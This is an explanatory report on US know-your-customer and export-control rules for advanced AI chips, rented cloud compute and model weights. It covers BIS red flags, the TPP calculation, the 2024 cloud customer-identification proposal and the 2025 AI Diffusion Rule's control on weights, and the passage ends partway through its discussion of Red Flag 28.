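# Know-your-customer screening for frontier compute and model weights

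## How customer screening works and what it is checked against

Know-your-customer (KYC) screening means establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the goods or service for, both before supplying it and throughout the relationship. The practice comes from finance, where many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions to combat money laundering and terrorist financing (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). Governments, particularly the United States, increasingly expect something similar of companies that make or sell specialised chips for advanced AI, firms that rent out the computing power, and developers who hand over model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which allow anyone with a copy to run and modify the model).

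Most of the law is American because the controlled chips are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later BIS (2023) extended the controls to more countries. Licence applications for those countries were presumed to be approved, but this presumption did not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Sellers therefore had to check a buyer's headquarters and ownership as well as its shipping address.

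### One order, step by step

In an illustrative order, a two-year-old data centre company in Southeast Asia asks a reseller for 128 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, 1,024 chips in total.

The reseller starts by collecting the company's registered name and number, its address, the names of its directors, and details of the account it will pay from. A cloud company would also collect the internet addresses from which the customer logs in. An export order usually involves several parties, and the reseller needs a name for each. BIS distinguishes the purchaser, who has contracted to buy the item; the intermediate consignee, an agent such as a bank or forwarding company that helps to deliver it; and the ultimate consignee, who finally receives it. The purchaser and ultimate consignee may be the same company.

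Next the reseller checks the details against a source other than the customer. An extract that the reseller gets directly from the company register is better evidence than a copy that the customer emailed. Then the reseller looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever names appear on its papers. It traces the shareholders up through any holding companies until it reaches people, and notes where the topmost company has its headquarters. This can be slow because each layer may be in a different country with its own register.

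The reseller then uses software to compare the names of the buyer, owners, directors, forwarder and bank with government lists of restricted parties. The software has to allow for misspellings and for the different ways of writing a Chinese or Arabic name in Latin letters, so it also flags people and companies that merely have similar names.

Screeners next check the end use, including where the servers will be located, who will run them, and whether the buyer will rent them out. A now-defunct rule on AI chips (BIS, 2025) set out questions of this kind for one type of export: whether the chips would go into a cluster, how much computing power the finished cluster would have, and whether outside parties would use it, for instance through a cloud service. Another provision required the final recipient to sign a certification, before the first shipment, that it would not pass the chips on to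 prohibited users. Later shipments needed no new signature.

A customer's signed statement can become outdated, which is one reason to keep monitoring after delivery. A customer who passed screening in March may be on a restricted-party list by June, or may have a new owner. According to *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance*, a law firm's 2024 summary, BIS advised banks to screen customers during and after onboarding, investigate warning signs after a transaction, and stop the next transaction with the same customer if necessary.

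After screening, the supplier goes ahead with the transaction, refuses it or reports it. Under BIS's KYC guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, exporters who still have doubts can either refrain from the transaction or submit all the relevant information to BIS, for example in a licence application, and wait for a response. Banks have more latitude. Being on an export list does not by itself bar a party from banking services, though BIS (2024) recommended that banks weigh it heavily.

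### Which chips count

How much scrutiny an order calls for depends partly on the chips, and BIS measures those by total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The industry counts each of these as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication, and including it puts chips that work with numbers of different lengths on a single scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800, the level at which a data centre chip enters the top control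 category. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also enters that category if its TPP per square millimetre is high enough.

The H100 is a useful example because its headline figure is misleading for this purpose. NVIDIA lists 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's specification page, *H100*, the asterisk means "with sparsity", a shortcut that exploits zeros in the data, and the value halves without it. BIS counts the figure without the shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 2 × 989.5 MacTOPS. Multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832, and the 16-bit figures give the same result. This is more than three times the 4,800 threshold but below 21,000, the ceiling for case-by-case licensing to China under a January 2026 BIS rule, which also sets a memory limit and other conditions.

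The licensing instructions reproduced on CustomsMobile require the exporter to add up the TPP of all the chips in an order. The illustrative order of 1,024 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 16,211,968, which is above the 12,000,000 threshold in the November 2026 rule on renting out chips. About 758 H100s would reach that threshold. This calculation is much easier than finding out about the customer, because it needs only published specifications. BIS has suppliers assume the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises.

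### Who can see what

Several companies handle an order like this one, and each sees part of it. The chip maker knows the server makers and distributors it supplies, but it can easily lose track of the buyer once a chip goes into another firm's server. It may hear from users again when they want repairs or software support. The server maker knows the configuration and the delivery address, and it learns more if its own engineers install the machines. BIS lists a customer's refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance as a warning sign. The reseller deals with the buyer directly, so it is best placed to ask questions, but it risks losing the sale by asking them. The data centre operator can inspect the racks to see whether the machines have arrived and can measure how much power they draw, but if it only lets floor space, it may know very little about what the machines are computing.

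A cloud company that sells Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) rents out processors, storage and networks over the internet. Its customers get remote access, meaning they use chips in someone else's data centre without possessing them. According to Allison and Triolo, such a company routinely collects names, addresses and other basic account details, and it can see when a customer uses a great deal of computing capacity. It would probably have to ask how the customer is training a model, how it tests the model for safety and whether intruders have broken into its systems, and then rely on the answers.

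MassPoint PLLC, a law firm, quotes BIS's observation that exporters generally have more information than banks about whether an item falls under the EAR at all. BIS's KYC guidance covers the information that comes to each firm and does not require these companies to share what they know with each other.

Suppliers differ greatly in what they can do after approving the wrong customer. The holder of model weights can examine a recipient before the transfer but sees almost nothing afterwards, unless the recipient runs the model on a system the holder controls. Officials can visit a site to count chips and compare serial numbers, but someone can move the chips the following week, and inspecting the racks does not reveal who is logging in from abroad. A cloud company can close an account on the day it learns who is behind it. The customer then gets no more computing from that company but keeps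 any model it has already trained and copied out.

Weights are a file, so once the recipient has a copy, the supplier cannot inspect it, switch it off or take it back, and the recipient can pass on further copies at almost no cost. BIS cited their "digital nature" when it warned cloud companies that weights trained for foreign customers might leave the country without a licence. Chip sellers and cloud companies have some chance to correct a screening mistake later, but nearly all the useful screening for weights has to happen before the transfer.

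### The records

A reference record is any outside record that a supplier checks a customer against. The main ones differ in who keeps them, how quickly they change and what they omit.

| Record | Who keeps it | When it changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List: named parties to whom suppliers may not send controlled items without a licence | BIS, after a vote by several agencies | When BIS publishes a change; no fixed schedule | Anyone BIS has not yet named, including new companies |
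| Military End-User List: named military users in China and a few other countries | BIS | When BIS publishes a change; no fixed schedule | Military users BIS has not named, whom the controls cover all the same |
| Specially Designated Nationals list: people and firms under sanctions | The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control | Often, but on no fixed schedule | Companies under sanctions only because of who owns them |
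| Consolidated Screening List: a combined search file | The Commerce Department, from its own lists and those of State and the Treasury | Daily | Whatever the source lists leave out |
| Company registers | National or local registrars | When a company files, often once a year | Usually the person behind a nominee shareholder, and what the company really does |
| Ownership registers | National authorities, in countries that have them | When a company reports a change | Owners below the reporting threshold; false reports |
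| End-use checks: official visits to confirm that goods are where, and used as, the buyer said | BIS and other US officials abroad | One visit at a time | Everything before and after the visit |
| Refusal lists | Each supplier for itself | When the supplier turns someone away | Customers whom only other suppliers have refused |

Most screening software starts from the Consolidated Screening List or from the separate lists behind it. The list doesn't cover every company subject to sanctions. As the National Law Review explains, the Treasury treats an unlisted company as blocked if sanctioned persons own half of it, so a search for that company's name may find nothing. According to the same article, the list will also stop being exhaustive for BIS restrictions on 10 January 2027, when the Affiliates Rule comes back from suspension and extends those restrictions to foreign companies that listed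 parties own by half or more.

The 2023 chip controls create a similar difficulty because they depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS does not publish a list of all companies with a parent in China, so the supplier has to find this out from company registers.

How much a supplier can learn about a customer's ownership depends on the country. Many countries have public company registers that list directors and immediate shareholders, mostly as the company itself reported them. Registers of beneficial owners show who ultimately owns or controls a company, but access to them varies. In November 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the rule that had opened member states' ownership registers to the general public. Singapore keeps a central register of company controllers that law enforcement agencies can consult but private suppliers cannot. A reseller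 checking a Singapore buyer may therefore have to ask the buyer who owns it, even though the government has a record of this.

End-use checks come closest to direct evidence, because an official visits the site. They are scarce because BIS has few officers abroad relative to the number of shipments, and checks in China need the cooperation of the Chinese commerce ministry. Suppliers seldom learn the results. The main public record is BIS's Unverified List, which names parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm. A buyer's absence from the list does not show that it passed a check, since buyers no official has ever visited are also absent.

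Two of the warning signs in BIS's guidance depend on a supplier's own files. One is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, particularly if the supplier used to sell that company much the same product. The other is a new customer's request for a product that the supplier had designed or modified for a customer now on the Entity List. Government files don't contain records of the supplier's past orders, so a competitor that never dealt with the listed company would have little chance of noticing the connection.

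### What name matching can find

Suppose a supplier has 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are prohibited parties. Its screening software recognises 90% of the prohibited parties and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9 prohibited parties and about 200 customers whose names merely resemble a listed one. Only about one in 23 of these alerts is real. If each alert takes half an hour to review, compliance staff spend more than 100 hours on them, and they have to repeat some of that work whenever the lists change.

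Loosening the match does not help much. If the software caught 99% of the prohibited customers but also flagged 5% of the rest, the staff would have about 509 alerts to read and would find at most one more prohibited customer. Registration numbers, addresses and dates of birth help because they let a reviewer quickly dismiss chance resemblances.

All this assumes that the ten prohibited parties are on the lists under the names they use. Suppose instead that four of them order through front companies, which buy in their own names for a hidden party, and that no list contains those companies. Even software that matched names perfectly would then find six prohibited customers and pass the other four, because the front companies' names match nothing on the lists. To catch those four, the supplier needs a different record or has to notice something odd about the order.

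### Knowledge and red flags

The EAR deal with unusual orders through the supplier's knowledge. Many restrictions apply only if the supplier knows something about the end use, the end user or the destination. Under the definition BIS applies, knowledge includes being certain or nearly certain that a circumstance exists, as well as being aware of a high probability that it exists or will come about. Enforcers can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance" of them, so a supplier can't avoid the restrictions by declining to find out.

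Carlson and Huneke, in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*, trace the "high probability" standard to American anti-bribery law, which has used it since 1988, and the EAR adopted it in 1996. They cite a case in which four facts established that the defendant was aware of a high probability of bribery, though none of them proved a bribe. He knew that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state and that privatisations in such countries were especially prone to it. He also knew of press reports that his partner had acted corruptly before, and he had put shell companies between himself and the partner.

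Carlson and Huneke, who advise companies on such matters, expect export enforcers to build cases the same way, using published warning signs as circumstantial evidence. They think a supplier who sees such signs can proceed safely only after checks establish that no evasion will happen. This is a forecast about enforcement, and it is stricter than BIS's own wording, which lets a supplier proceed once it can explain or justify the signs.

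BIS calls these signs red flags, meaning circumstances that oblige a supplier to inquire further before going ahead. The January 2026 text of BIS's guidance lists 29 of them, one of which is suspended, and describes them as possible indicators of unlawful diversion. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer with little or no business background, an offer of cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance, and a freight forwarder as the final destination. The supplier checks for red flags, inquires about any it finds, and then reconsiders everything it has learned. If it cannot explain the red flags and ships anyway, it risks being deemed to have had knowledge in the legal sense.

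A company may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning relevant facts, for example by having its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the end use. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so salespeople need a way to raise doubts with someone senior enough to act on them.

Under the guidance, a supplier has no duty to verify or "go behind" what a customer tells it unless there is a red flag or an express requirement elsewhere in the EAR. This is reasonable, because most exports are innocent and a duty to investigate every buyer would fall mostly on honest trade. But the general export rules therefore require less than full KYC as banks practise it, which verifies every customer. They also favour a customer who has prepared well. The usual red flags pick out buyers who are evasive, vague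 or implausible, and a buyer with a website, a lease, a bank loan and a ready answer about end use may show none of them.

BIS has narrowed that gap somewhat for advanced chips. Under Red Flag 21, uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user in an order is itself suspicious, "in particular" for items such as advanced computing equipment, where a supplier would normally know. Under Red Flag 22, uncertainty about an item's licence history is also suspicious, for example when a data centre asks for servicing on machines it probably could not have got a licence to import.

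There is also no public register of licences, so the supplier will generally have to ask the customer for a copy of the licence. BIS has explained that a statute written to protect confidential business information requires it to withhold certain licensing information unless release is in the national interest.

In the illustrative order, the reseller cannot ship the 1,024 chips if the buyer will not say who will use them. If the buyer names a user who is not on any list, and the documents match, the reseller may well treat the red flag as resolved, even though most of those documents came from the buyer.

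## The 2024 United States proposal to identify cloud customers

The data centre company in the illustrative order could have avoided the reseller's questions by renting chips instead of buying them. In 2023 US cloud companies had no general duty to verify their customers' identity, and a Chinese company could rent chips from them that it could not buy without a licence. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed KYC checks on the cloud companies' largest AI customers. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that covered far more customers and required less information about each.

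### Why renting is easier to control than selling

Egan and Heim start from the fact that once a chip has been sold abroad, the US government can neither take it back nor control what its owner does with it. A few chips would matter little, but a buyer can accumulate enough for a large cluster, so export controls have to stop small sales as well as large ones. A rented chip stays in the provider's data centre, and the provider can cut a customer off at any time. The provider also already knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). A government could therefore leave small users alone, restrict large ones, and adjust the limit as circumstances change.

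For the same reason, they oppose a complete ban on renting computing power to Chinese customers, which a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have imposed. They expect a ban would cost American cloud companies business and push China to develop its own chips or find computing elsewhere.

Closing an account does not recover a model the customer has already copied, so the advantage over chip sales depends on identifying the customer early.

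Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers whose total use crosses a threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time, which would have covered only a handful of developers. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and a customer spending that much could afford to comply with the checks. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Training runs were growing quickly, so a fixed threshold would cover more customers every year, while better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

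Converting a bill into a FLOP count is simple. A 2023 executive order on AI set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it runs at 40% of that rate in practice, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. A customer renting 20,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 146 days, while the 1,024 chips in the illustrative order would need nearly eight years.

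Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which in the 20,000-chip example would come on days 73 and 117. The provider would complete its checks before the customer reached 100%, and would end access if the checks were unfinished by then. They doubt that a provider would often be surprised. A customer who wants thousands of scarce chips has to order them in advance, usually through a sales team, and they expect most customers to use either far less than the threshold or clearly more.

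For a customer above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of directors and senior managers. For each beneficial owner, it would record date of birth, nationality, home address, and the number of a government identity document. It would check this information against domestic and foreign government registries, ask for a general description of what the computing was for, and look into any subletting. It would also monitor for use that did not fit the stated purpose and keep records of refusals as well as approvals.

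The provider would then report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Some of the suggested factors are easy to apply, such as whether a customer is on the Entity List. Others are much broader, such as a director's affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, or large data transfers to or from such a country. Many ordinary researchers and businesses would match these broader factors, so a provider that reported every match would mostly report innocent customers. Egan and Heim offer the list as a starting point for consultation.

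### What BIS proposed

BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), proposed on 29 January 2024, combined instructions from two executive orders in one draft regulation. In Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US IaaS companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order was meant to address hackers who rent American servers for an attack and move to new ones before investigators catch up. In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the department to also propose requiring reports on foreign customers who train large AI models, and identity checks by foreign resellers.

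The proposal was broad because of the concern with hackers. An attacker may need only one cheap server, so BIS set no minimum size for identity checks. Its definition of IaaS covered free trials, virtual private servers, whole machines rented to one customer, proxy services and content delivery networks, but not domain name registration. Egan and Heim had suggested combining light checks on all IaaS customers under the 2021 order with thorough ones above a computing threshold. BIS adopted the light checks, but for large training runs it proposed a report to the government instead of a deeper investigation by the provider.

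Each provider would have to write a Customer Identification Program, a plan for collecting, checking and storing customers' details. The provider could adapt the plan to its products and customers, as long as it met minimum standards. For failed checks, the plan would have to set out when the provider would refuse an account, how long a customer could use one while checks continued, when the provider would close it, and how a legitimate customer could get a mistake corrected. BIS asked for comments on whether providers might let customers use an account before verifying them. If they could, someone who needed a server for one afternoon might finish before being verified.

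Every year the provider would update its plan and certify to the Commerce Department that it complied. It would also state how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and record what it did in each case. Officials could inspect the written plan, but BIS had not decided whether to approve plans itself or require audits. Experience in banking suggests that this choice matters. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

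Providers would have to collect at least each customer's name, address, email addresses and telephone numbers, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access or administer the account. They would collect this information from all customers, including Americans, because they would first need to determine which customers were foreign. They would then verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using documents, other evidence or both, until they had a "reasonable belief" about who each one was. BIS left out national identity numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to collect.

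Customers themselves would supply most of the information that providers would use to tell foreign customers from American ones. BIS evidently saw this as a difficulty, since it asked whether the proposed data would let providers distinguish the two accurately.

BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. If five people each hold a fifth of a company, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider would have to decide whether any of them has substantial control. BIS asked for comments on how to define "substantial control". Owners who joined an account later would go through the same checks as the person who opened it.

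Providers would keep a description of the evidence a customer gave, the checks they made and how they resolved any discrepancy. They would keep these records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and restrict access to people who needed to see them.

American resellers would count as providers and need their own plans, although they could adopt their supplier's plan by agreement. A US provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if that reseller maintained a plan meeting the same standards, and the provider would have ten days to produce a copy if the Commerce Department asked for one. If there was evidence that a reseller was not carrying out its plan, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would rely on the foreign reseller's files instead of verifying the reseller's customers itself, and would probably learn of a failure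 only after something had gone wrong. The proposal excluded US cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries from the definition of a US provider, as industry commenters had asked.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification requirements by showing that its security practices were good enough to deter abuse. The Secretary of Commerce could grant the exemption after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could limit it to one type of account or one foreign reseller. The proposal did not settle which practices would qualify, so a provider could not have known in advance whether its application would succeed.

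Breaking the rules could lead to civil or criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. The Secretary could also bar or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in a particular country, after an investigation found a pattern of malicious use.

### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have to report when it had knowledge of a transaction that might let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. BIS defined knowledge much as the EAR do, so awareness of a high probability would be enough. The report would identify the customer with the same details the provider collected for the account, and disclose that the training run existed. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions for a covered model separately and update them as the technology changed.

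A cloud provider has to recognise a training run before it can report it. Providers promise their customers confidentiality, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Heim, Fist and colleagues examined how much a provider could learn without seeing that data in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They concluded that billing records and basic technical data on hardware use would probably reveal the type of workload, such as large-scale training or inference (running a finished model to answer users), and how much computing it had used.

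The amount is the more reliable of the two because the provider already meters it, but it covers all the computing the customer rented, including failed attempts and experiments. Egan and Heim note that these can make a project's total two to four times the computing used in the final training run. A customer billed for 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that.

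A provider has to infer the type of workload from patterns in how its chips are used. Training and inference both keep large numbers of chips busy, but they tend to differ in how the chips are networked and how long they run, and perhaps in the traffic between them. Heim and colleagues claim that providers could likely develop methods to tell the two apart, but they do not show that an existing method does so with a known error rate. They list resistance to deliberate disguise among the unsolved problems. They also think that a provider cannot currently determine what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A provider could thus report with some confidence that a foreign customer had used enough computing for a very large model, and with less confidence that it had trained one. It could hardly judge from these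 records whether the model would be useful to hackers.

Splitting the work between providers weakens both inferences. If the customer with the 20,000-chip project spreads it evenly over three cloud companies, each company sees a third of the threshold, which is below even the first warning, and the work may look like an ordinary medium-sized project. Banks had the same problem when they had to report cash transactions above $10,000 and some customers began making several smaller ones, a practice known as structuring.

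Chips working on one AI training run exchange data constantly, so developers prefer a single well-connected cluster. Structuring would slow the run down by dividing it between companies, though a project made up of separate smaller jobs is easier to divide. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about their customers, which may conflict with antitrust law because the providers are competitors. They suggest official guidance on what is permissible, and a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without disclosing the rest. A customer using a different company name at each provider would still go unnoticed unless the providers also matched owners. BIS left providers free to share information about threats but did not propose that they add up a customer's use across companies.

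### A foreign company with an American subsidiary

Suppose a company headquartered in China sets up a subsidiary in Delaware, and the subsidiary asks a US cloud company for 20,000 H100s. It gives a Delaware address, a US bank account and a US phone number, all genuine.

Under the BIS proposal, the subsidiary is a US person because it is an American company. The provider collects its details but must verify them only if there is a foreign beneficial owner. If one Chinese founder owns 60% of the parent and the subsidiary discloses this, the scheme works as intended, because the provider must verify the founder's identity. If the parent has thousands of shareholders and none holds 25%, verification depends on whether an individual at the parent exercises substantial control. Only individuals count as beneficial owners, so the parent company cannot be one. A provider could meet the minimum requirements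 without recording where the ultimate parent is headquartered, even though that location determines whether BIS's 2023 chip controls presume approval of a licence.

If the subsidiary does not disclose its parent, the provider needs an outside record, but Delaware's company register does not list shareholders. Egan and Heim hoped a federal rule might help. Starting in January 2024, it required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so this subsidiary would not have to report.

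The duty to report training runs has a similar weakness. It applies to transactions with foreign persons, which an American subsidiary is not. The duty would cover a subsidiary's transactions only if the provider knew, or had strong reason to suspect, that the subsidiary was acting for its foreign parent. Engineers logging in from China every day would give the provider good reason to suspect this, and their IP addresses would be on file, but staff working from an office in the United States would not leave that evidence.

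Egan and Heim's scheme does better here because it applies to any customer above the threshold, American or foreign. The provider would have to identify the subsidiary's owners, directors and sources of funding before supplying that much computing. Heim and colleagues also recommend extending the government's scheme to domestic customers who train frontier models, though mainly to help officials see domestic safety risks. Either change would make the provider ask who owns the subsidiary, but the answer might be false, and the provider would have few American records to check it against.

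### The objections and BIS's replies

BIS had asked the public about identity checks in September 2021 and received 21 comments. It answered them in the 2024 proposal. The comments predate Executive Order 14110, so they cover the identity checks and the power to restrict accounts, but not reports on AI training.

Some commenters worried that the checks would conflict with the European Union's data protection regulation or California's privacy law, and others that they would disrupt negotiations over international data flows. BIS replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with these obligations, and that the law either did not protect the information or made an exception for this kind of need. It did not work through that argument for each type of data, as a European customer's lawyers would have wanted. The proposal protects privacy more concretely by limiting access to records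 and leaving out national identity numbers.

Most commenters expected the proposal to burden providers, and many thought the burden would be substantial. BIS answered that providers could scale their plans to their size and risks, and that many already collected the required data. Its estimates were very uncertain, with the number of affected firms ranging from 25, a core group of IaaS companies, to 1,837, which added every telecommunications reseller in the country because any of them might resell cloud services. Nearly all those resellers were small. BIS estimated that writing a plan would take an operations manager about two weeks and that teaching foreign resellers about the rules would take about three weeks. It could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers know, and it left out the resellers' own costs. For comparison, Egan and Heim cite an estimate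 that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Their own scheme would be much cheaper than checking every account because it covers so few customers.

*Loss of customers.* Commenters warned that the Secretary's power to restrict accounts would drive foreigners to cloud companies based elsewhere. Identity checks could have the same effect on customers who value anonymity. BIS replied that before using the power, the Secretary would have to consider whether it put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage or harmed legitimate business. That safeguard covers only individual decisions to restrict accounts, so it would not stop customers from leaving because of the checks. Egan and Heim take that risk seriously and want other countries to adopt matching rules, starting with those that host many data centres. That would take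 years of diplomacy, and until it succeeded, providers abroad could advertise that they required less identification.

Some commenters thought the proposal futile because malicious customers know how to get past identity checks. BIS answered that providers could choose methods suited to their risks, monitor doubtful accounts and close those they could not verify. The commenters were probably right about small accounts, where a hacker with stolen details only has to get past an automated form once and can open another account the next day. It is harder to keep up a false identity through months of negotiation over thousands of chips. Egan and Heim also point out that few customers need that much computing, so government investigators could check some of them directly. The objection is therefore stronger against BIS's broad identity checks than against a scheme for very large customers.

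### What became of the proposal

According to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, the 2021 order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules. The department did not send a draft to the White House for review until August 2023, and comments on the published version were due by 29 April 2024. The law firm Gibson Dunn warned in its briefing *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* that companies might soon face new obligations and steep penalties.

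In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had contained the instruction to require identity checks by foreign resellers and reports on AI training. The basic identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in his first term. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a 2025 message to Congress, still listed that order as part of the national emergency over cyberattacks. BIS could therefore have dropped the AI provisions and gone ahead with the rest.

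There is no sign that the 2024 proposal was enacted. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 to October 2026. The accompanying statement of priorities described three Bureau of Industry and Security actions as the most important: replacing the Biden administration's rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, adding copper products to a tariff, and easing controls on drones. It also mentioned further export rules on AI, but the cloud proposal was never part of the export regulations.

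The rule's absence from a list of priorities is weak evidence that it was abandoned. It was also missing from the four BIS actions in the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2025 fiscal year, written before the revocation, which suggests it had already lost momentum under Biden. No final rule or withdrawal notice was evident by October 2026, so the proposal is best described as dormant, though its formal status remains uncertain. The November 2026 rule on renting out advanced chips is a separate measure. Because a proposed rule is not legally binding, this one has not required any cloud company to write a Customer Identification Program or report a foreign customer's training run.

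## The 2025 export control on model weights and its removal

Unlike the cloud proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's next attempt took legal effect, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule rationed advanced chips by country, but it also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, describes this requirement as the first export control on model weights.

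### Which weights needed a licence

BIS keeps a list of items subject to export controls, each with a code. The rule added code 4E091 for the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on narrower data, but excluded collecting and preparing the data.

BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, based on evidence that models of a given design improve with more compute. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling smaller models would have achieved little.

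Published weights were exempt, however much computing had gone into them. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold in January 2025. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now, partly because small research groups could study them and work on defences. A company could also train a published model further and export the private result without a 4E091 licence, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was the higher of 2 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model. If matching that model took 4 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 10^26 of its own.

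Code 4E091 also excluded some closed-weight models, whose weights the developer has not published. A closed model was excluded if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the number needed to match that published model, whichever was higher. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a weaker model when they could download a stronger one for free.

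The second number is hard to determine because it depends on how good a developer's methods are, and BIS noted that closed developers were getting more capability out of the same computing. Exporters could classify their own models, using guidance on BIS's website or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute (a government testing body) and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide. Neither number reflected what a model was for. A model trained mostly on biological data could use less computing than a general chatbot, fall outside the control, and still be more dangerous in its own field.

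If a developer in another country trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to the EAR, US export law also covered the model's weights. The weights remained controlled even if they were later fine-tuned on uncontrolled machines.

BIS put no new limits on using a model over the internet. A foreign customer could still query a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel outside software uses to reach it, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

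### The exception for trusted destinations

The licence requirement applied to every country. BIS would by default refuse an application if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside 19 trusted destinations: the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. Switzerland, Poland, Israel and Singapore were not on the list.

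Companies from the 19 countries usually did not need a licence. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let them receive controlled weights anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, provided they stored the weights at a site that met BIS's security standards. Buyers of chips under the same exception had to sign a certificate, but recipients of weights did not. The exporter had to establish where the recipient's group had its headquarters and whether the site met those standards.

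Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the site standards. Every year an accredited outside assessor had to attest that the site met a high federal standard for cloud security. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and turn away people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of a country under an arms embargo. It also had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each interface.

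If the permitted rate would let the weights leak out within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions such as answering queries. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so the restriction would apply at about 127 kilobytes per second or more.

### Red Flag 28, step by step

A transfer within the United States is harder to screen because nothing is exported at first. For example, a Swiss drug maker's Delaware subsidiary might rent a cluster from a US cloud company and train a model above the threshold. When the run ends, the subsidiary takes the weights and could send them to Switzerland the same afternoon.

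BIS added Red Flag 28 to its KYC guidance. It applied to any company about to provide computing that would help train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were outside the 19 trusted destinations.

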